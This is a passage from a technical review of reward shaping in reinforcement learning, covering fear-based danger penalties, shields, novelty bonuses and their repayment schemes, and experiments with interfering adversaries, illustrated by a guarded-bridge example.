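In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some agents with intrinsic fear survived for millions of steps after only a few hundred catastrophes, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the classifier's output passed 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. In the good runs, it often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent earlier and more gradual warning. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20, and found that radii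 wider than prior knowledge would suggest often worked best. A wider radius puts more states in the danger zone, which can raise ε, so the radii that worked best tend to weaken the guarantee.

The other three tests were Atari video games, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5. The program counted each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the DQN in all three:

- In Seaquest, a diver shoots fish and must surface for air. The agents with intrinsic fear died less often early on, but later accepted more deaths in exchange for more points. Overall they died about as often as the DQN.
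- In Asteroids, a ship shoots rocks and must not hit them. The improvement was larger than in Seaquest.
- In Freeway, a chicken scores by crossing a busy road. The DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved quickly.

Freeway violates the 2016 assumption, since the chicken can't score without walking through traffic. The penalty helped anyway, because the agent had learned nothing and so had no good policy for the penalty to disrupt. Results like this show that the penalty can speed up learning and stop forgetting, but they don't measure how far the final policy is from the optimum. None of the five games has an adaptive adversary, since the fish, rocks and cars are hazards in a fixed game and don't adapt to the agent's policy.

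### A guard on the best route

A guard at a chokepoint puts danger exactly where the bound is weakest. Suppose he blocks 40% of attempts to leave B for G, and the penalty λF(B) is 0.04. The agent pays it on each arrival in B, including each time a block leaves it there. The value of B satisfies

v = 0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.04 + 0.9v)

which gives v = 0.9125. From S, the bridge is worth −0.04 + 0.9 × 0.9125 = 0.781, down from 0.844. The detour is still worth 0.810, so the agent takes the detour and loses 0.034 in task return.

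With discounting, the bound on the total loss is the penalty times the expected discounted number of arrivals in B. For the bridge, that number is 1/(1 − 0.9p), or 1.56 at p = 0.4, so the bound is 0.0625. This bound is nearly twice the difference between the routes, so it can't rule out the wrong choice. The bound also grows with p as long as the bridge remains the better route, because each block causes another arrival.

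The penalty also reduces the share of attempts the guard has to block before the agent prefers the detour, from about 53% to about 29%. At the lower threshold, the agent's loss is 0.054, the maximum the bound allows.

The guard may keep the agent off the bridge even after he leaves. In the capture example, the classifier gave B a value of 0.69. Once the guard leaves, the open bridge is worth 0.90 − 0.69λ to the agent, which is less than the detour for any λ above 0.13. An agent that stops using the bridge adds no new safe crossings to its lists, so the estimate stays high until random exploration takes it back there. Lipton and colleagues wanted the classifier to retain dangers that the agent no longer meets, but this means it also retains dangers that no longer exist.

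### Caution or invariance

If the same −0.04 is used as the potential of B, the bridge stays at 0.844, so it adds no lasting caution. A penalty does add lasting caution, because it changes the optimal policy. If caution means accepting a lower task return for less danger, no method can both provide it and guarantee policy invariance. The exception is when two policies have the same task return and one is safer, because a small enough penalty then selects the safer one without lowering the task return.

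Some designers want to change the optimal policy. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) considers an agent that must move around obstacles. When the penalty starts only at an obstacle's surface, the optimal policy leaves almost no gap between the agent and the obstacle. The paper adds a position-dependent cost that moves the penalty boundary outwards, so the new optimal policy keeps a distance. It calls this reward augmentation to distinguish it from potential-based shaping.

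The argument is strongest when the task reward understates harm. At p = 0.4, an agent that takes the bridge expects 0.56 discounted blocks per trip. If each block does damage worth more than 0.06 that the task reward leaves out, the detour is the better route. Potential-based shaping would preserve the wrong policy, while the penalty of 0.04 on B would correct it. A designer who knows the damage can put it in the task reward and use a potential to speed up learning. A danger penalty is a crude substitute for when nobody can quantify the harm, since it penalizes the agent for entering B even when nobody blocks the agent.

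*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that for any tolerance δ above zero, every sufficiently large penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe, meaning roughly that its discounted risk of breaking the safety constraints stays below δ. The agents in that paper also earn a bonus for acting unpredictably. The proof assumes the agent has actions that allow it to stay safe. If an adversary can force a violation from every state, no safe policy exists, however large the penalty.

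Large penalties can also hinder learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a safeguard replaces each unsafe action with a nearby safe one, and the agent learns from a penalty on the unsafe action it proposed. With a simulated quadrotor drone, only the larger penalties gave stable learning and fewer interventions. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, a small penalty worked best. The best actions for that task were usually unsafe, and the best safe action lay on the boundary of what the safeguard allowed. An agent facing a guarded bridge has the same conflict between danger and progress.

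### When the penalty never stops

A danger estimate that is slightly positive everywhere penalizes the agent for staying alive. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues encountered this problem in Sidewalk, a simulated street where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the road (*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, 2025). Stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct signal that it did something wrong.

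They trained a memory network on 38 short sequences of images that approach the road and 38 that don't. During training, the agent receives a penalty when its last few views resemble the dangerous sequences closely enough to pass a threshold. An earlier version of the method compared single images and had no such cut-off. All agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, and episodes lasted at most 150 steps. The averages are over five runs of 1,000 episodes:

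| Agent | Episode length | Danger penalty per episode | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single images | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

With single images, the agent received a penalty of about 0.49 per step, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. Its best option was therefore to end the episode early, and its episodes were about half as long as those of the agent with no penalty. Sanchez and colleagues call the constant penalty a living cost. It is the reverse of the constant bonus that made the agent on the map prefer longer routes.

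The two lower thresholds removed most of the living cost and kept the agent off the road for longer. At a threshold of 0.95, episodes were no longer than without any penalty. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that their agents can solve the task, but the average task reward never rose above 0.001, and the best figure they list for any of these agents is 0.082. A method that relied on known optimal policies averaged 0.769. With the penalty, the agents learned to avoid the road but hardly ever reached the goal. Sidewalk has no adversary, but one who could make ordinary views resemble the dangerous sequences might bring the living cost back.

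### Risk penalties in traffic

A designer can set a limit on average danger and let the program find the λ that enforces it, instead of choosing λ by hand. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this for a simulated car in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*. Their danger estimate, which they call "potential risk" ("potential" here only means "possible"), is a weighted sum of the predicted cost (collisions and red-light violations) and the uncertainty of that prediction, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The program subtracts λ times this risk from the value of each action. It raises λ when the average risk is above the limit and lowers λ when it is below. Like intrinsic fear, this is a plain penalty, so it can change the optimal policy.

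Their task reward shows why one might want that. The car loses 1 point for a collision, earns 100 for reaching the destination, and earns points for speed at every step.

The predictions come from networks arranged in levels. The lowest level predicts what happens next from the current situation alone, and each higher level also receives the prediction of the level below. Hu and colleagues base this on k-level reasoning, a model from game theory in which each player assumes that the others think one level less deeply. On a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, the trained agents had these results in tests:

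| Method | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 72% | 24% |
| Same algorithm with a limit on safety costs | 81% | 17% |
| Earlier fear-inspired driving method | 88% | 12% |
| Hu and colleagues | 95% | 5% |

Removing the levelled reasoning raised the collision rate late in training from 6% to about 11%, and removing a module that adjusts the safe distance to other cars raised it to about 9.5%. Hu and colleagues did not test their method without the risk penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. The closest evidence is in the second row of the table, where limiting safety costs reduced collisions from 24% to 17%. The other cars followed the simulators' built-in driving programs, with some randomness. They could brake suddenly or cut in, but they did not learn to exploit the agent's caution, as a human driver might by pushing into a gap that the agent is sure to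 leave.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise keeps the average of a predicted fear signal below a set limit. It proves that the penalised values of any fixed policy are well defined, so repeated updates converge to them. However, the policy that maximises these values can still differ from the best policy for the task.

Both driving papers also set a separate penalty for actual safety violations, large enough that a path leading to one always has a lower return than a safe path. The calculation of the penalty's size assumes that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps once it is unavoidable. An adversary who traps the agent and then delays the violation could break that assumption.

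### Opponents that move

Estimating danger is harder when its source moves. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study shields, which are programs that block risky actions instead of penalising them. Their shield is given the possible transitions but has to estimate their probabilities by counting how often each occurs. It allows an action if the estimated chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps is at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those closest in estimated safety to the safest one available.

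In four of the five test environments, the hazards are fixed, such as holes or a stationary predator. Most versions of the shield could apply the 95% rule there most of the time after one or two updates, with 1,000 episodes between updates. In the fifth, the agent flies an aircraft and must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The shield's estimates improved most slowly in this environment, and it mostly used the fallback rule. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a randomly moving opponent takes more data to learn than a static obstacle. The size of the task doesn't account for the difference, because one fixed-hazard environment has more states (2,000) than the aircraft task (1,665).

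The final policies in the aircraft task were no safer with the default shield (unsafe in 8.3% of episodes) than without a shield (7.3%). The agent had found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the danger estimates for that route became precise. The shield rated unexplored alternatives as more dangerous only because it had less data on them, so it kept the agent on the familiar route.

The agents without a shield received a strong penalty for each safety violation, so their results also test how well penalties work. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into an unsafe state, then follows that road for 100 steps. Despite the penalty, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. Brorholt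 and colleagues attribute this to the frequent positive rewards, which outweighed the penalties. Discounting probably contributed too. With their γ of 0.9, a penalty 50 steps ahead has about 0.5% of its full weight when the agent chooses a road.

A penalty on danger states would reach the agent earlier than a penalty on the violation itself, but only if the fear radius is large enough. The shield also has to look far enough ahead. When it looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, it allowed the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were again unsafe. When it looked ahead 100 steps or more, it blocked that road, and no episodes were unsafe.

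Shields also reduce task reward by making the agent more cautious. On the two roads, the safer policy earned 5.12 instead of 9.57. Near the gravity well, the default shield cut unsafe episodes to about 4% but also lowered the reward from 30.35 to 8.27. On the map at p = 0.4, a shield that treated every block as a safety violation would keep the agent off the bridge, which is also the effect of the 0.04 penalty.

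The other plane in the aircraft task moves at random with fixed probabilities, so the agent could learn them by counting enough of the plane's moves. An opponent that changed its behavior whenever the agent changed its route would keep making the old counts wrong, whether they were used for a shield or a danger penalty.

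## Proofs and experiments on learned visitation estimates

Extra rewards can also come from an agent's record of the states it has visited. Unlike a danger penalty, which keeps the agent away from some states, a novelty bonus leads it to states it would otherwise miss. Such a bonus can change the optimal policy too, and researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. An adversary that blocks the agent complicates the use of these bonuses, because it also changes which states the agent visits.

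### Rewards for novelty

The simplest bonus counts the visits n(s) to each state and adds α/n(s) to the reward on each arrival, so the first visit adds α and the second α/2. In tasks with camera images or continuous positions, an agent rarely reaches exactly the same state twice. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives. Pseudo-counts also count visits to similar states. Other bonuses use the error of a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will see next, with larger errors giving larger bonuses. The error shrinks in familiar places because the network has had practice there.

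Prediction errors can also stay high for reasons other than novelty. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put a screen of flashing random images in a simulated maze. Random images are unpredictable, so the prediction errors stayed high and the agent kept watching the screen.

A related method, random network distillation (RND), is less prone to this. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The bonus is the second network's error. But once agents trained with RND run out of new states that are easy to find, they start to seek out risks. Researchers call this "dancing with skulls" when it happens in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

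A novelty bonus can change the optimal policy even when nothing is random. Suppose that on the unguarded map the agent earns α for its first arrival in each cell except G, and that the counts restart every episode. The bridge then returns 0.90 + α and the detour returns 0.81 + 1.9α, because the detour passes through one more cell. For any α above 0.1, the agent takes the detour. This bonus never fades because the counts restart, whereas it would fade as visits add up if the counts ran through all of training. The prediction error on random images never fades either.

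### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect its bonuses until the last step of the episode and then take them all back. Write F₀, F₁ and so on for the bonuses in an episode of N steps. In place of a bonus, the last step earns

−( F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ )

The powers of γ offset the discounting of the last step, so the discounted bonuses and repayment add up to zero on every path. On the map with α = 0.1, an agent that crosses the bridge unblocked earns 0.1 for reaching B and loses 0.111 on the step to G. If the guard blocks it twice, it earns 0.1, 0.05 and 0.033, then loses 0.236. After discounting, the total is zero in both cases.

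The proof rests on a general condition. From time t onwards, potential-based shaping changes the expected return by

E[ γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ ]

If, for every t, this leftover doesn't depend on the action at time t, the optimal policies stay the same. Earlier methods made each term independent of that action separately, by setting the final potential to zero and fixing Φₜ before the agent chose its action. In Forbes and colleagues' method, both potentials depend on the agent's behaviour, but the difference between them doesn't depend on its next action, because it equals minus the bonuses collected before time t, adjusted for discounting, which no later action can change.

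This works only if later actions can't change the size of an earlier bonus. Counts and prediction errors meet this requirement, but empowerment, a bonus for states where the agent's future actions strongly influence what happens, does not.

Because a large deduction at the end of each episode cancels the bonuses, the agent may at first learn that places near the end, including the goal, are bad. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before adding them up for the final deduction. The extra reward then averages about zero at every step and still totals exactly zero over each episode.

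The first tests used DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Only the goal gives a task reward. The bonus was α/n(s), with counts that restarted every episode, so stalling could pay. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step costs at most 0.005 of the goal's reward, while a second visit to the same spot earns 0.0125. The table gives the number of training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal, in millions, and its average episode length afterwards:

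| Extra reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus with normalised repayment | 1.67 / 36.4 | 1.67 / 51.8 | 1.26 / 51.2 |
| Bonus alone | 1.46 / 37.3 | 2.88 / 60.5 | 6.07 / 62.0 |
| Bonus with plain repayment | 2.29 / 37.1 | never | never |
| None | 2.95 / 35.9 | never | never |

At the two higher values of α, agents that kept their bonuses took 9 to 11 steps longer per episode than agents with normalised repayment. Agents with plain repayment never learned the task at these settings, although plain repayment has the same guarantee. At the lowest α, the bonus alone gave the fastest learning. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy task, an agent may learn that the bonuses cancel out before it has solved the task, and then stop exploring. They ran 16 copies of the environment in parallel for each setting but mention no repeated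 training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

In Cliff Walking, a Q-learner must walk along a cliff edge to reach a goal. Forbes and colleagues deliberately gave it an RND bonus large enough to distract it. Over ten runs, agents with RND alone or with plain repayment didn't reach the goal, while agents with normalised repayment did as well as agents without any bonus. On a longer cliff of 50 columns, no agent settled on a reliable route, although normalised repayment gave a better average return than no bonus (p < 0.05). These results are good evidence that repayment can undo the harm of a bad bonus, but only weak evidence that it speeds up learning.

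### When episodes run long

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested the same method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, the deduction that cancels earlier bonuses multiplies the earliest ones in the longest episodes by about 10¹⁹. After a few deductions of this size, the agent could no longer learn, although the guarantee still held. It stood still and never scored a point.

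A later method, generalised reward matching, shortens the loan. The agent repays each bonus D steps after earning it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. In between, the extra reward at step t is

Fₜ − Fₜ₋_D / γᴰ

With D = 1, this is potential-based shaping in which the potential on arrival in a state is the bonus for reaching it, divided by γ. Short delays worked best in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but even with D = 1 the agents scored lower than agents that kept their RND bonus (p = 0.009 with normalisation and 0.031 without, with ten runs of each).

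Bahrpeyma describes a weaker guarantee that Lidayan and colleagues proved in 2025 for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If the potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's task return eventually comes within any chosen distance of the optimum. Once the potential has little room left to rise, no policy can gain much from it. The theorem doesn't establish how long the return takes to get that close.

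### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

Cancelling the whole bonus is stricter than policy invariance requires. It would remove even a bonus equal to the task reward, which doubles every reward and so changes no optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* introduces action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which leaves such bonuses unchanged and allows their total to depend on the agent's actions.

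The method needs separate estimates for the task and for the bonuses. Let V be the expected task return from the current state under the agent's current policy, and Q the expected task return if the agent takes a particular action first. Let V_I be the expected total of future bonuses. For an action that earns a bonus F and leads to s', the program calculates

Ω = (V + V_I) − (Q + F + γV_I(s'))

This is how far the action falls short of the agent's usual behaviour when bonuses count. The program then applies two rules, where ε is a tiny positive number:

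- If the action is worse than usual for the task (Q < V), the program adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus. This lowers the bonus if it would otherwise make the action look as good as usual.
- If the action is at least as good as usual for the task (Q ≥ V), the program adds max(0, Ω). This raises the bonus if the action would otherwise look worse than usual.

On the map with the guard at p = 0.8, a bonus of 0.2 for stepping onto the bridge misled the agent earlier. If the agent currently takes the detour, then V = 0.81 and V_I = 0. The bridge has Q = 0.643 and F = 0.2, so Ω = −0.033. The program lowers the bonus by slightly more than 0.033, which brings the bridge's total value just below 0.81, so the agent correctly stays on the detour.

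If the agent currently takes the bridge, V = 0.643 and V_I = 0.2. The detour is worth 0.033 less than the bridge, so the program adds a bonus of that size to it. Both routes are now worth 0.843, and the agent is indifferent between them.

The theorem handles such ties by assuming that training never ends in an unstable policy. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state would be no worse for the agent before the change and strictly better after it. Taking the bridge is unstable because the detour is equally good beforehand, and the bridge looks worse once the agent has switched. With exact values, the two rules ensure that an action looks at least as good as usual exactly when it is at least as good for the task. The paper uses this to prove that any stable policy the agent converges to is optimal for the task. Unlike repayment, the proof doesn't require episodes to end.

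In practice, the values come from neural networks that are still learning. The experiments used *Montezuma's Revenge* with RND, with 20 runs for each of the main methods. The best version introduced the correction gradually during training, when the estimates had become more reliable, and it scored higher than RND alone (p = 0.038). Applying the full correction from the start also scored higher than RND on average, but the paper reports no significant difference from RND. Both corrected versions beat Behboudian and colleagues' method of fading the advice out (p < 0.0001), whose scores fell quickly as the bonus neared zero halfway through training. These results show that correction can keep a bonus useful in a hard game, but not that the final policies were optimal.

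### Counting successes and failures

A visit count alone does not distinguish states on the way to the goal from other states. Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, count each state's visits separately in successful episodes (N_S) and failed episodes (N_F). They base the extra reward on the state's success rate, N_S/(N_S + N_F).

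Early in training, this rate would rest on very few visits. The program therefore draws a random number from a Beta distribution, which represents how uncertain the rate still is. Its average is

(N_S + 1)/(N_S + N_F + 2)

The draw for an unvisited state can be any number between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Most early episodes fail, which lowers the average for visited states and makes new ones relatively attractive. As visits accumulate, the draws settle close to the true rate. In continuous tasks, nearby states contribute to each other's counts.

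The program scales the number, multiplies it by a weight λ and adds it to the task reward. Nothing subtracts it later, so like the danger penalty, it isn't potential-based shaping. Ma and colleagues argue that the bonus stays in line with the task because it tracks success, but that doesn't make the optimal policies the same. On the unguarded map, every trip succeeds, so every cell soon has a success rate close to 1. With λ = 0.6, their default, and rates scaled from 0 to 1, the agent earns 0.6 for each step it starts in B, L1 or L2. The bridge then returns 1.44 and the detour 1.84, so the agent takes the longer route. (The bonus for S is the same on both routes.)

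The method still performed well in experiments. Compared with ten other algorithms, it had the highest average return, including ties, in 12 of 14 tasks with very sparse rewards. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it scored 167.1, while the same learning algorithm without shaping scored 0. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 6,738, against 5,494 for RND and 6,829 for a newer version of RND. Replacing the random draws with the plain success rate cut the return for making a simulated humanoid stand up from 79.8 to 9.8. The results also depended heavily on the weight λ. In a task where a four-legged robot had to stand up, the method scored 94.9 with λ = 0.6 and 3.2 with λ = 1.

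### A second agent that places the rewards

In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2022) train a second agent, the Shaper, to decide where extra rewards would help the first agent, the Controller, learn the task. In each state, the Shaper decides whether to switch shaping on, which incurs a small penalty. While shaping is on, the Shaper picks a number for each state, and the Controller receives an extra reward of γ times the new number, minus the old one. The Shaper receives the Controller's reward minus its own penalties, plus a bonus when the Controller visits rarely seen states. This bonus is never added to the Controller's own reward.

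The Shaper's numbers work like potentials, so they cancel in the sum of the extra rewards, as in standard potential-based shaping. Because shaping can start and stop mid-episode, the proof also requires the number to be zero at every switch. The extra rewards then add up to zero, and the Controller's optimal policies stay the same.

The paper says that this condition is easy to ensure, but the published algorithm has no step to ensure it. Suppose that on the map with p = 0.8, the Shaper assigns 0 to S and 0.3 to B, and switches off once the agent is in B. The agent receives a shaping reward of 0.27 for stepping onto the bridge, and no later shaping reward cancels it. The bridge appears to be worth 0.913, so the agent takes the wrong route.

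Mguni and colleagues also prove that the two agents' learning converges, and that after enough training the Controller does at least as well as it would have alone. In one of their mazes, a large empty area attracted agents trained with an RND bonus, while the Shaper learned to put no rewards there. The method clearly outperformed the best alternative on two of four benchmark tasks and matched it on the other two. It did much worse in Ma and colleagues' comparison, scoring 3.8 on the four-legged robot task, where one standard algorithm without shaping scored 31.6. Tuning may explain part of this, since Mguni and colleagues found that the switching fee has to suit the environment.

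### Blocked visits and outdated counts

None of these experiments had an adversary, so the effects of interference below are arguments from the formulas, not measured results.

Each time the guard blocks the agent, the visit count for B rises although the agent has not reached the goal. At p = 0.8, one trip over the bridge involves five arrivals in B on average, four of them after a block. After 100 trips by each route, the program has counted about 500 visits to B but only 100 to L1, so the bonus for B is about a fifth of the bonus for L1. If the guard blocks every attempt, B soon counts as thoroughly explored even though the agent has never crossed from there to the goal.

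When the counts restart with every episode, blocks have the opposite effect. Each block leaves the agent at B, which counts as another visit and earns a further novelty bonus. At p = 0.8, these repeat visits add about 0.77α to the expected return of the bridge, on top of the α for first reaching B.

A guard who acts at random can have the same effect as the flashing screen. If the agent earns a bonus for errors in predicting whether a crossing will succeed, and the guard blocks with probability p, the best possible prediction has an average squared error of p(1 − p). This is zero for a guard who always or never blocks, but 0.25 for one who blocks half the time. Training cannot reduce this error, so the agent would keep earning a bonus for trying to cross the bridge.

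Success counts go out of date when the guard moves. Suppose he captures the agent on 90 of 100 trips over the bridge and then leaves. The average estimate for B is 11/102, or 0.11. Ma and colleagues' algorithm only adds to its records, so the estimate would reach one half only after 80 successful crossings in a row. If the guard moves to the detour instead, where 100 trips have succeeded, the program keeps giving a high bonus for L1 and L2. Their estimates fall to one half only after 100 captures in a row.

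The guarantee for repayment still holds, provided the episode ends. The extra rewards add up to zero on every path, whatever the counts are and whatever the guard does, so they don't change any policy's return against any guard. Worst-case optimal policies and equilibria therefore stay the same. A guard who holds the agent in B forever prevents the repayment, unless a time limit ends the episode and triggers it.

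Learning is more vulnerable, because a guard can increase the deduction that later cancels each bonus. If the guard blocks the agent 50 times before letting it cross, the first bonus of 0.1 alone leads to a deduction of 21.6 on the step to the goal, where the task reward is only 1. An agent that has learned from this step may avoid the goal for a long time. Cancelling each bonus after one step prevents this, since the deduction is then only the bonus divided by 0.9, however long the guard delays the agent.

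The cancellation in Mguni and colleagues' guarantee holds against any guard as long as the Shaper's numbers are zero at every switch. But their proof that learning converges assumes that the environment's statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. A guard who adapts to the Controller violates this assumption, so the Controller is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as it would alone.

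ADOPS depends most on accurate estimates. Suppose the agent learned to take the bridge while it was open, again with a bonus of 0.2 for stepping onto it. Its estimates are 0.90 for the bridge and 0.81 for the detour. When a guard arrives with p = 0.8, the detour is still worse according to the old estimates, so ADOPS makes no correction. The bridge is now worth 0.843 with its bonus, more than the detour's 0.81, so the agent has reason to stay on the wrong route until its estimates catch up. A guard who moved every time the estimates caught up could keep them permanently out of date.

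Outdated estimates cause a different problem when the guard leaves. The agent is now on the detour and still values the bridge at 0.643. One early form of novelty bonus rewards actions the agent hasn't taken recently. That bonus would grow until the agent went back to check the bridge, but ADOPS caps it so that the bridge always looks slightly worse than the detour. As with the danger penalty, only random exploration can then correct the estimate.

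## Experiments with opponents that block or disrupt

In a few experiments, agents learned with shaping rewards while another player interfered with them. The experiment most similar to the guard on the bridge also comes closest to testing a learned danger estimate as a shaping potential.

### Adversaries on a grid

In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained a Q-learner to cross a six-by-six grid from one corner to the opposite one. An ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and running into the adversary gives −100. An episode ends at the goal, after a collision or after 100 steps. The shortest route takes ten steps, so no agent can score more than 91.

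Two of the adversaries move back and forth over three or five cells beside the goal. A third is itself a Q-learner that receives a reward of 100 for each collision. All results are averages over 50 runs of 2,000 episodes.

In the first set-up, the agent knew only its own position. By the end of training, it collided with the learning adversary in 86% of episodes, with the three-cell patrol in 40% and with the five-cell patrol in 20%. When it could also see the neighbouring cells, the rates fell to 41%, 7% and 0%. Its average reward in the last episode was then 91 against either patrol, the highest possible, even without reward shaping.

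The experimenters tried their defences only against the learning adversary, with an agent that could see the neighbouring cells:

| Defence | Collision rate at the end | Total reward over 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | −208,903 |
| Shaping by distance to the goal | 5% | 45,240 |
| Shaping by estimated safety | 30% | −126,488 |
| Modified Q-learning | 0% | −200,477 |

The modified Q-learner takes its second-best action whenever the best one leads into the adversary's cell. It stopped colliding with the adversary, but its average reward was −100 per episode, which is what an agent gets by wandering until time runs out. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues show a path on which the agent was heading for the goal, turned aside to avoid the adversary and never arrived. This agent has the lowest collision rate of the four, but its reward is barely better than that of the agent with no defence.

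Both shaping rewards have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The paper prints the first potential as the number of steps to the goal, which would penalize the agent for each step towards it. The program presumably used minus the distance, as Ng and colleagues did, given how well the agent learned. The paper doesn't mention setting the potential of final states to zero. The potential is already zero at the goal, and after a collision or a timeout the leftover potential is at most 10 points, which is small compared with the 191 points between the best success and the mildest failure.

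The second potential is the learned danger estimate:

Φ(s) = r × p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of the agent's moves into cell s that ended without a collision, and r is the task reward it received there. This potential reduced collisions only slightly, and the agent still lost 63 points per episode on average. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues attribute this to the adversary's movement, which makes past collisions in a cell a poor predictor of future ones.

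The formula also gives riskier cells a higher potential. An ordinary step has a reward of −1, so a cell that has always been safe gets a potential of −1, while a cell where 30% of moves ended in a collision gets −0.7. The goal has a potential of about 100, and a collision in a usually safe cell produces one near −100. If the program keeps these values when the episode ends, policy invariance fails too. A danger potential with the right sign might have done much better, or the adversary's movement might have made it fail too.

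The study also used a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a model of the trained agent's behaviour. With the distance potential, the agent had a 10% chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps, compared with zero in the other three cases. The 10% is hard to reconcile with the same agent's average reward of 29 in the last episode. If the 29 counts only the task reward, the agent must have reached the goal in at least two thirds of the runs. Some of the reported standard deviations are also impossible. One is 667 for the adversary's reward, which can only be 0 or 100 in an episode. The large difference between the two potentials is probably real, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

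### Two learners and three equilibria

The effect of shaping on the final policy is easier to see in a game whose equilibria are known. Devlin and Kudenko used a two-step game that Grześ later used for a counterexample. The first player chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch worth 10 if the players' actions match and −10 if they don't. The three equilibria are the safe branch and the two ways of matching.

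Two Q-learners played 100,000 episodes in each of 100 runs. Every shaped version gave the start a potential of 5 and the risky branch a potential of 10. The helpful version also assigned 15 to the state after a match, while the misleading version assigned 15 to the state after a mismatch. Each episode includes a further step out of that state, on which the program subtracts its potential, which avoids the error with final states.

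Without shaping, the players ended up matching 72% of the time. With the helpful potential, they always ended up matching, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than players without shaping ever became. With the misleading potential, they never ended up matching. They settled on the safe branch, a worse result, after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for players without shaping.

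This is consistent with the equilibrium theorem, which guarantees that shaping preserves the set of equilibria but doesn't determine which one the players learn. The misleading potential initially draws the players towards mismatches. The first player finds that the risky branch usually brings a penalty of 10 and switches to the safe one. The second player then has little chance to learn how to match, because the players reach the risky branch only when the first player explores. Neither player can gain by being the only one to change policy, with or without shaping.

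Devlin and Kudenko also tried a reward that isn't potential-based, with a bonus of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch. The total reward was then 30 for a mismatch, 20 for a match and 9 for the safe branch. The players learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. Because the equilibria are known, this result can be attributed to a change in the game, and the previous result to the players choosing a different equilibrium of the original game.

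The two players share a reward, so neither is an adversary. The passenger in the self-driving car comes closest to interfering, but also wants to reach the destination.

### Soccer players who attack the ball

In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) moved to a harder task, taken from simulated robot soccer. A team of keepers tries to hold on to the ball in a small area, while a team with one player fewer, the takers, tries to win it. The takers learn, so shaping helps the side that disrupts. The keepers are hand-coded, according to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, 2013), so they are part of the environment. The game still has several learners because the takers have to adapt to one another.

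One potential encouraged the takers to spread out. Another assigned roles, so that one taker tackled while the others marked opponents, and a third combined the two. Performance was measured by how long the keepers kept the ball, averaged over at least 25 runs. Even without shaping, the takers outperformed learning takers from earlier work. With two takers against three keepers on a 20 by 20 pitch, they won the ball in 4.8 seconds on average.

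On a larger 50 by 50 pitch, takers with shaping needed less training to reach a stable joint policy. When three takers faced four keepers, shaping also led to a different joint policy, which won the ball sooner. Devlin and colleagues warn that a misleading potential could have worsened final performance, but they chose the published results to illustrate the benefits.

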